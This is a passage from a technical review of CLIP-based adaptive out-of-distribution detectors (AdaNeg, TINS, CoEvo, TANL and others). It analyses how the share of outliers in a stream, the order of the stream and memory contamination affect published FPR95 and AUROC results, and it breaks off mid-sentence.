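The far-OOD result for TINS may understate its performance. Its figures for iNaturalist and Textures are identical on the Four-OOD benchmark and OpenOOD, while AdaNeg's FPR95 on Textures is 31.27% on Four-OOD and 21.40% on OpenOOD. The two benchmarks evidently test Textures differently, so Yang and colleagues may have reused their Four-OOD results instead of running OpenOOD's version.

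Near-OOD gains can be larger with other ID datasets. With CIFAR-100 as ID, AdaNeg lowers NegLabel's near-OOD FPR95 from 71.44% to 59.07%, and TINS lowers it to 33.44%. The TINS figure averages 51.32% on CIFAR-10 and 15.57% on Tiny ImageNet. CIFAR-10 closely matches CIFAR-100 in image style, but Tiny ImageNet's small pictures come from a different source, ImageNet. TINS may partly be detecting that difference in style rather than the unfamiliar classes.

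### Chest X-rays against CT scans

Zhang and Zhang also tested AdaNeg on medical images. The ID images were chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients and healthy people from the BIMCV-COVID19+ collection. The outliers were CT scans in one test and X-rays of hands in the other.

| Outliers | NegLabel AUROC | AdaNeg AUROC | NegLabel FPR95 | AdaNeg FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT scans | 63.53 | 93.48 | 100 | 100 |
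| Hand X-rays | 99.68 | 99.99 | 0.56 | 0.11 |

On CT scans, AUROC rises by 30 points while FPR95 stays at the worst possible value. This can happen if a small group of chest X-rays scores below every CT scan.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 chest X-rays score below every CT scan, and the other 950 score above every CT scan. A random chest X-ray then outscores a random CT scan 95% of the time, so AUROC is 95%. A threshold that accepts 95% of the X-rays must accept all 950 in the upper group. Accepting one more X-ray would lower the threshold to the highest score among the other 50, and every CT scan would then be accepted too. In general, an FPR95 of 100% means that about 5% of ID images score below all outliers, which limits AUROC to about 95%. AdaNeg's AUROC of 93.48% is close to that limit.

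The result would look very different at a slightly stricter threshold. Suppose the detector accepts 90% of the chest X-rays, and let $f$ be the share of CT scans that it then accepts. At most 90% of chest X-rays outscore an accepted CT scan, and at most 95% outscore a rejected one. AUROC is the average of these shares over all CT scans, so

$$0.9348 \leq 0.90f + 0.95(1-f)$$

which gives $f \leq 0.304$. Rejecting another 5% of the chest X-rays would therefore keep out at least 70% of the CT scans. A hospital might accept that trade if staff can check the rejected images, but it would have to know about the low-scoring group first. NegLabel has the same FPR95, so the memory did not create the problem.

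### How fair the comparison is

AdaNeg starts each outlier dataset with an empty memory, so it has to learn only one dataset at a time. Static methods gain nothing from this reset, which can therefore only favour adaptive methods.

InterNeg and TINS also have an advantage over methods that receive only class names because they use labelled ID images. These images alone improved a static word list by only about one point in Xu and colleagues' tests. Static detectors with more extensive training still trail TTL on the Four-OOD benchmark. MoFE, the best of them in Ye and colleagues' comparison, has an FPR95 of 20.02%, while TTL reaches 12.46% without ID images. Most of the far-OOD gain therefore seems to come from the stream, although ID images help filter what the detector learns from it.

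The developers also chose some settings using the same benchmark on which they report results. Yang and colleagues say they set TINS's temperature, cut-off for suspected outliers and penalty weight after analysing results on the Four-OOD benchmark. Tang and colleagues likewise examined CoEvo's main settings on ImageNet-1K. This probably inflates the results a little, but it is unlikely to explain gains of 10 or 15 points. TINS's AUROC stays between 98.26% and 98.51% for every number of groups tested from 2 to 10. On ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs of the same classes, its FPR95 is 8.05%, compared with 29.77% for NegLabel. That test uses the same four outlier datasets, so it checks the settings only against new ID images.

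NegLabel and CSP don't use the stream, so beating them shows that the stream contains useful information. A method with a complicated memory should also beat a simple method that uses the stream, such as CLIPScope, which relies on class counts and no negative words. CLIPScope accepts about 22% of outliers, only three points more than AdaNeg, which uses negative words and stored images. CoEvo and TANL improve on CLIPScope by about 12 points, which is much stronger evidence for their more elaborate updates than a comparison with NegLabel alone.

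## How results depend on the share of outliers

In Zhang and Zhang's main test on SUN, the stream has five ID images for every four outliers. In practice, an app that identifies garden birds might receive hundreds of bird photos for every photo of something else, while a wildlife camera set up for one rare species might record almost only outliers. The mixture matters for an adaptive detector because it affects what ends up in the memory. NegLabel gives an image the same score in any stream.

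### From admission rates to contamination

Suppose the gate admits a share $a$ of the outliers to the outlier memory and mistakenly admits a share $b$ of the ID images. If the stream contains $r$ ID images per outlier, the gate admits $rb$ ID images for every $a$ outliers. Contamination, the share of ID images among these admissions, is therefore

$$\frac{rb}{a+rb}$$

The table shows what enters the outlier memory for every 1,000 outliers in the stream if the gate admits 40% of outliers and 0.5% of ID images.

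| ID:OOD | Outliers admitted | ID images admitted | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 400 | 5 | 1.2% |
| 10:1 | 400 | 50 | 11% |
| 100:1 | 400 | 500 | 56% |
| 1000:1 | 400 | 5,000 | 93% |

The gate is equally accurate in every row. It wrongly admits one ID image in 200, which does little harm in a balanced stream but fills the memory with ID images when outliers are rare. Contamination reaches one half when $r = a/b$, which here is 80 ID images per outlier.

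The formula describes which images enter the memory, but they may later be evicted. When a row is full, AdaNeg keeps its lowest-scoring images, so clear outliers can displace a misjudged ID image in the same row. An ID image stored under a word that no outlier matches may never be displaced.

Some designs limit how clean the memory can be. DCAC's threshold is set to admit about 5% of ID images, so when ID images outnumber outliers 100 to 1, they would make up about 83% of the memory even if every outlier were admitted. OODD's queue for ImageNet has 2,048 places and no fixed cut-off. If a stream contains only 100 outliers, they can fill at most 5% of the queue, and ID images take up the rest.

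### AdaNeg on six mixtures

Zhang and Zhang tested AdaNeg on six mixtures of ImageNet training images and SUN outliers. For the two mixtures with the fewest outliers, they used all 1.28 million training images and varied the number of SUN images. For the other four, they used 40,000 SUN images and varied the number of ImageNet images. The table shows FPR95 in percent. AdaGap is their variant of AdaNeg with a gate that adjusts to the mixture.

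| ID:OOD | ID images | SUN images | NegLabel | AdaNeg | AdaNeg with AdaGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:100 | 400 | 40,000 | 22.42 | 21.00 | 20.50 |
| 1:10 | 4,000 | 40,000 | 21.11 | 12.49 | 12.22 |
| 1:1 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 20.99 | 9.81 | 9.73 |
| 10:1 | 400,000 | 40,000 | 20.92 | 15.61 | 12.98 |
| 100:1 | 1.28 million | 12,800 | 21.48 | 20.71 | 15.61 |
| 1000:1 | 1.28 million | 1,280 | 23.69 | 26.28 | 18.43 |

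AdaNeg more than halves NegLabel's FPR95 at 1:1. Its advantage shrinks to 5.3 points at 10:1 and 0.8 points at 100:1, and at 1000:1 its FPR95 is 2.6 points worse than NegLabel's. The standard test therefore uses a mixture close to the one in which AdaNeg helps most.

Zhang and Zhang attribute the decline to a growing proportion of misclassified images in the memory. They don't report that proportion, but the AdaGap results support their explanation, because AdaGap changes only which images enter the memory and restores much of the gain.

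Storing a husky as an outlier lowers the scores of similar huskies. This can lower the 95% threshold and let more outliers pass, which raises FPR95.

Contamination alone doesn't determine the results, because ID images in the memory don't cancel the benefit of the outliers stored there. With the admission rates from the example, the memory would receive 6,400 ID images and 5,120 SUN images at 100:1. A stored forest image can still help detect other forests if the husky images are in different rows, which may be why AdaNeg keeps a small advantage at this ratio. At 1000:1, the memory would receive the same 6,400 ID images but only 512 SUN images, so the harm would stay roughly the same while most of the benefit would disappear.

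The streams also differ in length, from 40,400 images to about 1.3 million. A stream of 10,000 ID images and 10 outliers has the same 1000:1 mixture, but the example gate would admit only about 50 ID images and 4 outliers. Such a small memory might do less harm, so the results don't establish a ratio at which AdaNeg is always worse than NegLabel.

NegLabel's scores don't depend on the mixture, so the variation in its FPR95, from 20.92% to 23.69%, gives some idea of the sampling noise. The highest value comes from the test with only 1,280 outliers. In that test, AdaNeg accepts about 33 more outliers than NegLabel, so harm is plausible, but its size is uncertain. AdaGap's improvement over AdaNeg, about 100 fewer outliers accepted, is more convincing.

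### Streams that consist mostly of outliers

AdaNeg also gains little at 1:100, lowering FPR95 by only 1.4 points. There are so few ID images that they barely contaminate the outlier memory. AdaNeg also stores suspected ID images under the class names, so the more likely problem is that outliers are stored there by mistake.

Suppose the gate admits 80% of ID images and 5% of outliers to the ID side. At a 1:1 ratio of ID images to outliers, 6% of the admitted images are outliers. At 1:100, the gate admits 320 of the 400 ID images and 2,000 of the 40,000 SUN images, so 86% of the admitted images are outliers. An outlier stored under a class name, such as a mountain scene, raises the scores of similar scenes. Most classes also have no ID images in the memory, since 400 ID images can cover at most 400 of the 1,000 classes.

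The TINS results are consistent with this explanation. Yang and colleagues tested TINS on mixtures with up to 50 outliers per ID image, and its FPR95 was slightly lower with 50 outliers per ID image (2.25%) than with one (2.47%). TINS represents the known classes by their names and by averages of labelled images, so misjudged outliers in the stream cannot alter these representations.

The measurements at this end are noisy as well. With 400 ID images, the 95% threshold depends on roughly the 20 lowest-scoring ones.

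### AdaGap: a stricter gate when one side is rare

AdaGap estimates the share of outliers from the detector's recent classifications, then makes it harder for images to enter the memory for whichever kind is rarer, inliers or outliers.

1. Record whether the NegLabel score suggests ID or outlier, and keep the 10,000 most recent judgements.
2. Divide the number of ID judgements by the total to get the estimated ID share $m$.
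3. Replace the gap $g$ with $\max(g,m)$ on the outlier side and with $\max(g,1-m)$ on the ID side.

The image enters the outlier memory if

$$S_{nl}(v) < \gamma\big(1-\max(g,m)\big)$$

and the ID memory if

$$S_{nl}(v) \geq \gamma+\max(g,1-m)(1-\gamma)$$

With AdaNeg's default threshold and gap, both 0.5, the cut-offs are:

| Estimated ID share | Outlier memory: score below | ID memory: score at least |
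|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.995 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.75 |

The cut-off of 0.005 is less extreme than it looks. With one ID label and one negative word, an image scores 0.005 when its cosine similarity to the negative word is 0.053 higher than to the ID label, and 0.25, the default cut-off, when it is 0.011 higher.

The stricter gate reduces contamination only if it cuts the admission rate of ID images by a larger factor than that of outliers. Suppose it lowers the rate for outliers from 40% to 25% and the rate for ID images from 0.5% to 0.02%. With 1000 ID images per outlier, contamination then falls from 93% to 44%. If both rates fell tenfold, contamination would stay at 93% and the memory would contain fewer images. This could well happen with near-OOD images, because many of them have middling scores. Zhang and Zhang's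 mixtures contain only SUN outliers, so they don't show whether AdaGap helps with near-OOD images.

On the SUN mixtures, AdaGap lowers AdaNeg's FPR95 by 2.6 points at 10:1, 5.1 at 100:1 and 7.9 at 1000:1, but makes almost no difference at 1:1. At 1000:1, AdaNeg with AdaGap has an FPR95 of 18.43%, about five points lower than NegLabel's. Using AdaGap by default would be reasonable whenever outliers may be rare, since it only requires keeping a queue of past judgements.

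However, FPR95 is a poor guide to practical performance at 1000:1. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID images rejects about 64,000 of the 1.28 million. The three detectors correctly reject between 944 and 1,044 of the 1,280 SUN images, so only about one in 62 to 69 rejected images is an outlier. A user would probably choose a threshold that rejects far fewer ID images, and the published results don't show which detector is best at such a threshold.

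### When the estimated share is wrong

AdaGap cannot count the real ID images, only those the detector judges to be ID. Suppose it judges 95% of ID images and 20% of outliers to be ID. If the true ID share is $p$, the estimate is

$$m = 0.95p + 0.20(1-p)$$

The estimated ID share therefore always lies between 0.20 and 0.95, even if the stream contains only outliers or only ID images. With 1000 ID images per outlier, the last 10,000 images include about 10 outliers and 500 ID images misjudged as outliers. The estimated ID share is then 0.95 instead of the true 0.999, and the cut-off for the outlier memory is 0.025 instead of the 0.0005 that the true share would give.

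The same limitation may explain why AdaGap improves AdaNeg by only half a point at 1:100. The true ID share at that ratio is about 0.01, which would set the cut-off for the ID memory at 0.995. With the assumed error rates, the estimated share is 0.21 and the cut-off is only 0.90, so many misjudged outliers could still enter the memory.

These numbers assume that every image counts towards the estimate. Zhang and Zhang's description leaves open whether images between the two default cut-offs count. If they don't, the admission rates used above (80% and 0.5% for ID images, 5% and 40% for outliers) give estimates from 0.11 to 0.994, which are closer to the truth at both ends. Anyone reimplementing AdaGap should check this in the published code.

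The estimated ID share is least reliable when the ID images look unfamiliar. If a stream of sketches contains no outliers but the detector mistakes 40% of the images for outliers, the estimate is 0.6. The cut-off for the outlier memory drops only from 0.25 to 0.20, although many ID images are likely to have low scores.

A wrong estimate can also make the gate too strict, so the detector learns less from the stream. But it cannot make AdaGap's gate looser than plain AdaNeg's and let in more misjudged images, because the maximum in each formula keeps the gap from falling below its default.

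### TINS and InterNeg from 1:50 to 50:1

Yang and colleagues combined 10,000 SUN images with between 200 and 500,000 ImageNet training images. The table shows FPR95 for TINS in percent.

| ID:OOD | 1:50 | 1:10 | 1:5 | 1:1 | 5:1 | 10:1 | 50:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TINS | 2.25 | 2.18 | 2.13 | 2.47 | 2.65 | 3.48 | 12.22 |

The FPR95 of TINS is stable up to 10 ID images per outlier (10:1), but more than triples between 10:1 and 50:1. InterNeg has a higher FPR95 at both extremes, with 3.80% at 1:50 and 15.66% at 50:1. Yang and colleagues report that TINS also beats NegLabel at every ratio.

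The sharp rise at 50:1 suggests that the safeguards in TINS reduce contamination but don't eliminate it. At the admission rates in the first example, contamination would increase from 11% at 10:1 to 38% at 50:1. TINS rejects learned texts that resemble the average image of a class too closely, but an unusual ID image may produce a text that passes this test. The mixtures stop at 50:1, so they don't show whether TINS eventually becomes worse than NegLabel, as AdaNeg does.

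Six of the seven results are better than the 3.84% that TINS achieves in the standard SUN test. This may be partly because the mixtures take their ID images from the ImageNet training set, which TINS also uses to build its class averages. The averages use only 16,000 of the set's 1.28 million images, so direct overlap should matter little. Still, comparisons between the mixtures are safer than comparisons with the standard test.

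### CoEvo's test and its uncertain labels

Tang and colleagues tested CoEvo, which starts with NegLabel's words, on five mixtures of ImageNet and SUN. They describe combining 10,000 SUN images with 100, 1,000 or 10,000 ImageNet images for the first three mixtures, and 10,000 ImageNet images with 1,000 or 100 SUN images for the other two. The table shows FPR95 in percent under the ratios printed in the paper.

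| Printed ID:OOD | NegLabel | CSP | AdaNeg | CoEvo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:100 | 23.00 | 20.00 | 28.00 | 17.00 |
| 1:10 | 20.50 | 18.00 | 14.00 | 6.70 |
| 1:1 | 21.55 | 16.78 | 8.01 | 5.27 |
| 10:1 | 25.92 | 19.50 | 10.08 | 5.76 |
| 100:1 | 19.69 | 17.95 | 17.40 | 14.77 |

The ratios may be the wrong way round. With only 100 outliers, FPR95 in a single run must be a whole percentage, but the results in the 1:100 row are whole numbers and the 100:1 results are not. Either the paper reverses the ratios, or it calculates the error rate over ID images instead of outliers.

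The results would fit Zhang and Zhang's better if the ratios were reversed. AdaNeg's gain over NegLabel at 10:1 would then be 6.5 points, close to the 5.3 points in their test, and AdaNeg would do harm in the mixture with the fewest outliers. That harm is only five percentage points, which amounts to five images in a test with 100 images of one kind.

CoEvo is the best method in every row under either interpretation. Its advantage over NegLabel is 14 to 20 points in the three middle rows but 5 to 6 points in the two extreme rows, so the adaptive threshold evidently doesn't make CoEvo independent of the mixture. A test at 1000:1 would be informative, because CoEvo gives its stored images much more influence than AdaNeg does.

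### Streams without outliers

If a stream contains no outliers, every image in the outlier memory is a misplaced ID image, so contamination is 100%. FPR95 and AUROC are undefined because both compare ID images with outliers. The relevant measures are how many ID images the detector rejects at a threshold fixed in advance, or how many it accepts and classifies correctly.

Zhang and Zhang discuss this case but do not test it. If the estimated ID share reaches 1, AdaGap's cut-off for the outlier memory is 0 and no more images can enter. But the estimate reaches 1 only if the detector classifies 10,000 images in a row as ID. If it misclassifies 5% of ID images, as assumed above, the estimate stays at 0.95 and ID images that score below 0.025 still enter the memory.

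Cao and colleagues' results show that a clean stream can hurt filtering, since AdaND wrongly rejected more ID images in one until they inserted noise images. The gain that Zhu and colleagues measured in a clean stream was in classification, not filtering.

TANL, the method in *Activation Matters*, also uses noise images, but only to fill its outlier queue at the start. If its gate wrongly admitted 0.5% of ID images, a stream of 60,000 ID images with no outliers would replace all the noise with 300 misjudged images. TANL would then choose its negative words entirely by comparing these with correctly judged ID images. AdaND avoids this problem by adding noise throughout the stream.

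CoEvo's moving threshold always divides the scores into two groups, even when all the images are ID. If most scores in a clean stream are close to 1 and a few are much lower, the threshold might settle at 0.7. With a margin of 0.5, images below 0.35 would then enter the outlier memory, which is a looser rule than AdaNeg's fixed cut-off of 0.25.

The harm also depends on how much the memory affects the score. A contaminated memory can lower an ID image's final score by at most 0.1 in AdaNeg but by up to 0.8 in CoEvo. A user who expects long periods without outliers can measure this harm by running the detector on known ID images at a fixed threshold and checking whether it rejects more of them over time.

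## How results depend on the order of the stream

An adaptive detector can end up with different memories after seeing the same images in a different order. A photo app may receive birds, cars and receipts mixed together, while a wildlife camera records deer for a week and then only hikers for a day. The published tests cover random shuffles, streams with ID images and outliers in separate blocks, outliers whose type changes, and streams too short to fill the memory.

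### Random shuffles

Zhang and Zhang ran AdaNeg on three random orders of the ImageNet test data and measured AUROCs of 96.64%, 96.65% and 96.69%. Ye and colleagues did the same with TTL and got 97.34% twice and 97.2% once. For TINS, Yang and colleagues found a spread of 0.04 points in AUROC and 0.09 in FPR95. All three groups conclude that their method is robust to the order of the images.

The tests rule out a lucky order as the explanation for the headline results. They provide little evidence about streams in which neighbouring images resemble one another, because different shuffles affect the memory in much the same way. With five ID images for every four outliers, a shuffled batch of 256 contains about 114 outliers, with a standard deviation of 8. Every batch therefore has nearly the same mixture, and the common kinds of outlier appear early in the stream. A shuffle would almost never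 produce an hour of images from one camera position or forty consecutive uploads of the same dog.

### ID images and outliers in separate blocks

Fu and colleagues tested CLIPScope on two extreme orders, all ID images first and all outliers first. CLIPScope did best with the outliers first, with an AUROC of 96.0%, compared with 95.3% in the standard test.

Its class counts suggest why. Suppose a stream has 50,000 ID images, 50 per class, and 10,000 outliers, of which CLIP assigns 1,000 to "lakeside". If the outliers come first, "lakeside" holds about 9% of all counts by the end of their block. If they come last, its share stays under 2% because the ID images have already been counted, so the penalty is much weaker.

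Yang and colleagues repeated the test with InterNeg and TINS. The table shows average FPR95 in percent on the Four-OOD benchmark.

| Order | InterNeg | TINS |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.04 | 6.72 |
| All outliers first | 9.11 | 5.57 |
| All ID images first | 4.08 | 3.55 |

The TINS paper presents these results as evidence of robustness, since TINS beats InterNeg and NegLabel (25.40% in any order) in every order. The ranking is stable, but TINS's lead over InterNeg shrinks from 7.3 points in random order to 3.5 with outliers first and 0.5 with ID images first. Oddly, both methods do better in the two extreme orders than in random order. On Places, InterNeg's FPR95 falls from 27.11% to 9.28% when the ID images come first.

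The probable reason is that the evaluation pools scores from different times, though the published tests don't check this. The detector scores each image using its memory at that moment, and the evaluator later compares all the scores with one another. When the ID images come first, the detector scores all of them before it has learned anything from an outlier.

Suppose a detector gives these scores:

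| Image | Before it has stored 100 outliers | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| ID image | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Outlier | 0.8 | 0.5 |

At any given moment, the detector ranks every ID image above every outlier. Suppose it receives 1,000 ID images and 1,000 outliers. If all the ID images come first, they score 0.9 and no outlier scores above 0.8, so FPR95 is 0%. In random order, about 900 ID images arrive late enough to score 0.7, so the threshold must drop to 0.7 to accept 95% of ID images. That threshold also accepts the 100 early outliers that scored 0.8, so FPR95 is 10%, even though the detector is equally good in both cases.

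An even cruder score, which ignored the images and fell from 1 to 0 during the stream, would have a perfect FPR95 if the ID images came first and the worst possible FPR95 if the outliers came first.

InterNeg's results fit this explanation. It doesn't correct for the size of its text bank, so its scores fall as it learns, and it gains 10 points from having ID images first, compared with 3.2 for TINS. But falling scores should hurt when outliers come first, so they can't explain why both methods also do better in that order. The bank may benefit in that case from filling up with texts from outliers alone. By the time ID images arrive, texts far from the known classes occupy all 2,000 places, and a text learned from a misjudged husky has little chance of getting in.

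An evaluator could separate the quality of the memory from the effect of pooling by pausing the updates at several points and scoring the same set of images each time. Ranking the images separately at each point would avoid comparing scores from different times.

Block tests would be especially useful for methods that set their threshold from recent scores. CoEvo's adaptive threshold can use a sliding window, and TANL's uses the latest 20,000 images. A block of 50,000 ID images would push every outlier out of TANL's window, and the threshold would then separate ID images from one another. Tang and colleagues report no block test for CoEvo.

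### A fixed threshold when scores drift

No single threshold chosen in advance works throughout the stream for the detector in the example, because the threshold must be above 0.8 at first and no higher than 0.7 later. Known ID images score 0.9 at the start, so a threshold of 0.85 looks sensible and correctly rejects the first outliers. Once the detector has stored 100 outliers, ID images score 0.7 and it rejects all of them. A threshold of 0.6 would work from then on, but it would have accepted every early outlier.

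This failure can leave the published metrics unaffected. When ID images come first, the example detector has an FPR95 of 0%, but a threshold of 0.85 would reject any further ID images that followed the outliers.

How far scores can drift depends on the method. In AdaNeg, an image with a NegLabel score of 0.95 has a final score of 1.045 while the memory is empty and between 0.95 and 1.05 later. A threshold of 1.0 would accept this image at first but might reject it later. Drift can be larger in CoEvo, where the stored images have 80% of the weight in the final score. TINS averages over its negative texts, so scores don't fall just because the bank grows, but replacing those texts can still change the scores.

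A user with some known ID images could store their vectors, rescore them regularly with the current memory, and reset the threshold to accept 95% of them. Rescoring takes little compute because CLIP's image encoder doesn't have to run again. It must not add these images to the memory, and the images need to resemble the ID images that currently arrive. Without such images, the user can update the threshold from the stream itself, as CoEvo does, but this only makes sense while the stream contains both ID images and outliers.

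### When the type of outlier changes

Yang and colleagues also ran TINS on the four outlier datasets in sequence without emptying its bank between them. The table shows FPR95 in percent, with the result for TINS without its buffer in parentheses.

| Order of arrival | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist, SUN, Places, Textures | 0.21 (0.17) | 5.32 (6.38) | 12.29 (13.68) | 22.84 (37.18) | 10.17 (14.35) |
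| SUN, Places, Textures, iNaturalist | 0.91 (3.49) | 3.84 (4.04) | 12.64 (14.43) | 23.71 (37.73) | 10.28 (14.92) |
| Places, Textures, iNaturalist, SUN | 0.89 (2.90) | 5.24 (7.17) | 12.73 (12.50) | 22.75 (33.21) | 10.40 (13.95) |
| Textures, iNaturalist, SUN, Places | 0.72 (1.54) | 6.51 (20.16) | 12.82 (21.11) | 10.09 (10.12) | 7.54 (13.23) |

Averaged over the four orders, TINS has an FPR95 of 9.60%, compared with 6.72% when its memory is reset before each dataset. The usual resets therefore lower its FPR95 by almost three points. The buffer makes almost no difference in the standard test, but without it, removing the resets more than doubles the average, from 6.68% to 14.11%. That is still well below NegLabel's 25.40%, so even an outdated memory helps on average.

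Arriving late raises FPR95 most for Textures, from 10.09% when it comes first to 22.84% when it comes last. The rate is no lower than that when Textures comes second, directly after Places, so a single earlier dataset is enough to cause the increase. Results on Places hardly change with its position as long as TINS uses the buffer.

Having Textures earlier in the stream also hurts detection on SUN. Without the buffer, SUN's FPR95 is 6.38% when it follows only iNaturalist but 20.16% when it follows both Textures and iNaturalist. NegLabel's FPR95 on SUN is 20.53%, so almost none of the benefit of adaptation remains.

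Whichever of Textures and scenes comes later in the stream does worse, which suggests that the bank tends to keep texts learned earlier. If the texts learned from one were consistently farther from the known classes than those learned from the other, they should displace the other texts when they arrive later.

The test covers only abrupt changes, and no earlier type of outlier returns. If one did, a memory that changes slowly might work better, because the old texts would become useful again.

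### Why a ranked memory renews itself slowly

TINS's bank, OODD's queue and AdaNeg's full rows all keep the most extreme items so far. As more candidates arrive, it gets harder for a new one to enter, even if the stream has not changed.

Suppose a memory has $M$ places, $n$ candidates have already competed for them, and all candidates come from the same distribution. A new candidate enters only if it ranks among the top $M$ of all $n+1$. Each rank is equally likely, so its chance is

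$$\frac{M}{n+1}$$

For a bank of 2,000 places, the chances are:

| Earlier candidates | Chance that a new one enters |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 20% |
| 20,000 | 10% |
| 40,000 | 5% |

These figures assume that the new outliers produce items as extreme as the old ones. If the new items are less extreme, even fewer enter. In a first-in-first-out queue of the same size, by contrast, 2,000 new items replace all the old ones.

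TINS's buffer allows rejected texts to be considered again. Each random draw keeps about two thirds of the old texts, so about 30% remain after three draws, which take at least 6,000 candidates. This slow turnover is consistent with the results for Textures, where the buffer removes about half of the damage.

AdaNeg may adapt to a new type of image more easily than a single ranked bank, because it would probably store close-ups of fabric under different words from forests and streets. Many of the rows for fabric should still be empty when those images arrive. Zhang and Zhang empty the memory before each dataset, so their results can't confirm this, but DCAC's per-class caches do better than a single pool, which suggests that separate storage helps.

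AdaNeg's adaptive gate, AdaGap, can also delay learning when outliers arrive in a burst. It estimates the share of ID images from its latest 10,000 classifications. Suppose only outliers follow a long run of ID images, and AdaGap classifies every image correctly. After $k$ outliers, the estimated ID share is $1-k/10{,}000$, and the cut-off for the outlier memory is $k/20{,}000$. The cut-off is only 0.05 after 1,000 outliers and takes 5,000 to return to the usual 0.25.

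TANL renews its memory much faster. *Activation Matters* uses first-in-first-out queues so that the word selection follows recent images, and it adds information from the current batch partly to handle changes over time. Suppose a new type of outlier appears and each batch contains 128 of them, all of which pass the gate. In the first batch, they supply only the 5% of the outlier activation that comes from the batch itself. They then fill 128 of the queue's 300 places, which raises their share to about 46% in the second batch. After three batches, they have replaced everything from the old type in the queue, so TANL has to learn that type again if it returns.

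### Short streams and the first images

A short stream gives the memory little time to fill. Zhang and Zhang varied the number of test images from 90 to 90,000, always with five ImageNet images for every four SUN images, and Tang and colleagues did the same. The table shows FPR95 in percent. The first pair of results comes from Zhang and Zhang, and the rest come from Tang and colleagues, whose CoEvo starts with NegLabel's words in these tests.

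| Test images | NegLabel | AdaNeg | NegLabel (rerun) | CSP | AdaNeg (rerun) | CoEvo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 14.00 | 6.00 | 24.00 | 8.00 | 10.00 | 4.00 |
| 900 | 20.44 | 10.12 | 17.00 | 12.00 | 12.00 | 5.80 |
| 9,000 | 20.71 | 9.78 | 22.30 | 17.32 | 8.82 | 6.44 |
| 45,000 | 20.51 | 9.66 | 21.45 | 16.80 | 10.53 | 4.99 |
| 90,000 | 20.53 | 9.50 | 21.61 | 17.18 | 10.06 | 4.62 |

Starting with an empty memory seems to hurt AdaNeg's performance only a little. If AdaNeg did much worse on the first few hundred images than on later ones, the run with 900 images should have clearly worse results than the other runs, but it doesn't in Zhang and Zhang's test.

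Zhang and Zhang warn that the smallest run is an easier task, because 90 images are fewer than ImageNet's 1,000 classes. This explanation is doubtful for NegLabel, which compares each image with the same class names and negative words however long the stream is. In the rerun, NegLabel even had its highest FPR95 with 90 images. Chance is a more likely cause. With 50 ID images, the threshold depends on the two or three with the lowest scores, and a single misjudged outlier among 40 changes FPR95 by 2.5 points. (The rerun's figures for 90 images are all multiples of 2, as if Tang and colleagues had counted errors among the 50 ID images, a possibility that their tests of different mixtures also raise.)

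Tang and colleagues credit CoEvo's growing memory for its improvement from 6.44% to 4.62%. This is plausible, because the sampling error at 9,000 images is probably less than half a point. The result for 900 images doesn't contradict this explanation, since the sampling error there is about one point.

Other methods may need more images before they adapt. CLIPScope's class counts levelled off only after about 1,200 outliers. TTL updates its prompts once per batch of 64, so a stream of 900 images allows only 14 updates. Ye and colleagues note that larger batches make each update more reliable but allow fewer updates, so very large batches make detection worse.

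The results for short streams also pool all the images in a run, which can hide a poor start. The OODD and DCAC papers examine early batches separately and report unstable scores. In practice, the start-up phase depends more on the number of outliers than on the number of images. The runs with 900 images contained 400 outliers, all of them scenes. With one outlier per 100 ID images, a detector would have to process about 40,000 images to encounter 400 outliers.

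## Whether admission errors reinforce themselves

An admission error can reinforce itself in the following way only if the gate is adaptive, meaning that it uses scores the memory has already changed. Suppose a detector stores a husky as an outlier although "husky" is one of the named classes. Similar huskies then score lower, and the detector may reject some of them. An adaptive gate may also store those huskies as outliers, which lowers the scores of still more huskies. A gate that ignores the memory doesn't use the lowered scores, so the first error doesn't cause it to store more huskies.

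### Which gates depend on the memory

| Method | What the gate uses | Type of gate |
|---|---|---|
| AdaNeg, ANTS, DDE, Hu and colleagues' method | NegLabel score with the original words | Static |
| OODD | Similarity to a fixed set of ID features | Static |
| DCAC | Entropy of the original predictions | Static |
| PROTON, AdaND | Class probabilities from the frozen model | Static |
| TTL | The base detector's score, then a split by the adapted score | Mixed |
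| CoEvo | Text and image scores from the current memories | Adaptive |
| TANL | Score with the currently selected words | Adaptive |
| TINS | Score with the current learned texts | Adaptive |
| DynProto | Score corrected by its outlier proxies, after a start-up phase | Adaptive |

InterNeg probably belongs with the adaptive methods, because it uses its learned texts to compute the score it compares with its threshold. CLIPScope has no gate, and its counts use CLIP's original predictions, so one wrong count cannot cause another.

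A gate can have a moving cut-off without being adaptive. AdaGap, for example, adjusts AdaNeg's cut-offs to recent judgements, but those judgements come from the fixed NegLabel score. AdaNeg also uses that score to decide which images to replace in a full row, so misjudging one husky can't make another more likely to enter or stay.

In OODD, once the queue is full, admitting an ID image by mistake makes it harder for the next ID image to enter. The misjudged image replaces a less outlying one, which makes the entry requirement stricter.

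If CoEvo's gate wrongly admits one ID image to the outlier memory, it can then admit similar images. Suppose the cut-off for outliers is 0.2, and an ID image of a husky has a text score of 0.20 and an image score of 0.90. Its preliminary score is $0.8 \times 0.20 + 0.2 \times 0.90 = 0.34$, so CoEvo does not store it as an outlier. But if CoEvo has already stored a very similar husky under a negative label, the image score may drop to almost 0. The preliminary score is then about 0.16, and CoEvo stores this husky as an outlier too. CoEvo's moving threshold could prevent some of these errors, because it may fall when the scores of many ID images fall.

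TINS has a fixed cut-off of 0.3, but each learned text affects only one of its five groups of negatives. Suppose a husky scores 0.40 in every group. A text learned from a similar husky could lower one group's score to almost 0, but the average would still be about 0.32, above the cut-off. Two such texts in different groups would lower the average to about 0.24, and TINS would learn a text from this husky as well. For this to happen, the texts must also pass the method's comparison with the ID prototypes, which should reject most good descriptions of huskies.

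Adaptive gates can also repeat the opposite mistake, because one outlier stored under a class name may let similar outliers into the ID memory.

### A simple model of the feedback

The contamination formula for a static gate can be extended to include feedback. Suppose the stream has 10 ID images per outlier, and the gate admits 40% of outliers and, with a clean memory, 0.5% of ID images. Let $c$ be the contamination of the outlier memory, and suppose contamination raises the admission rate $b$ of ID images as follows:

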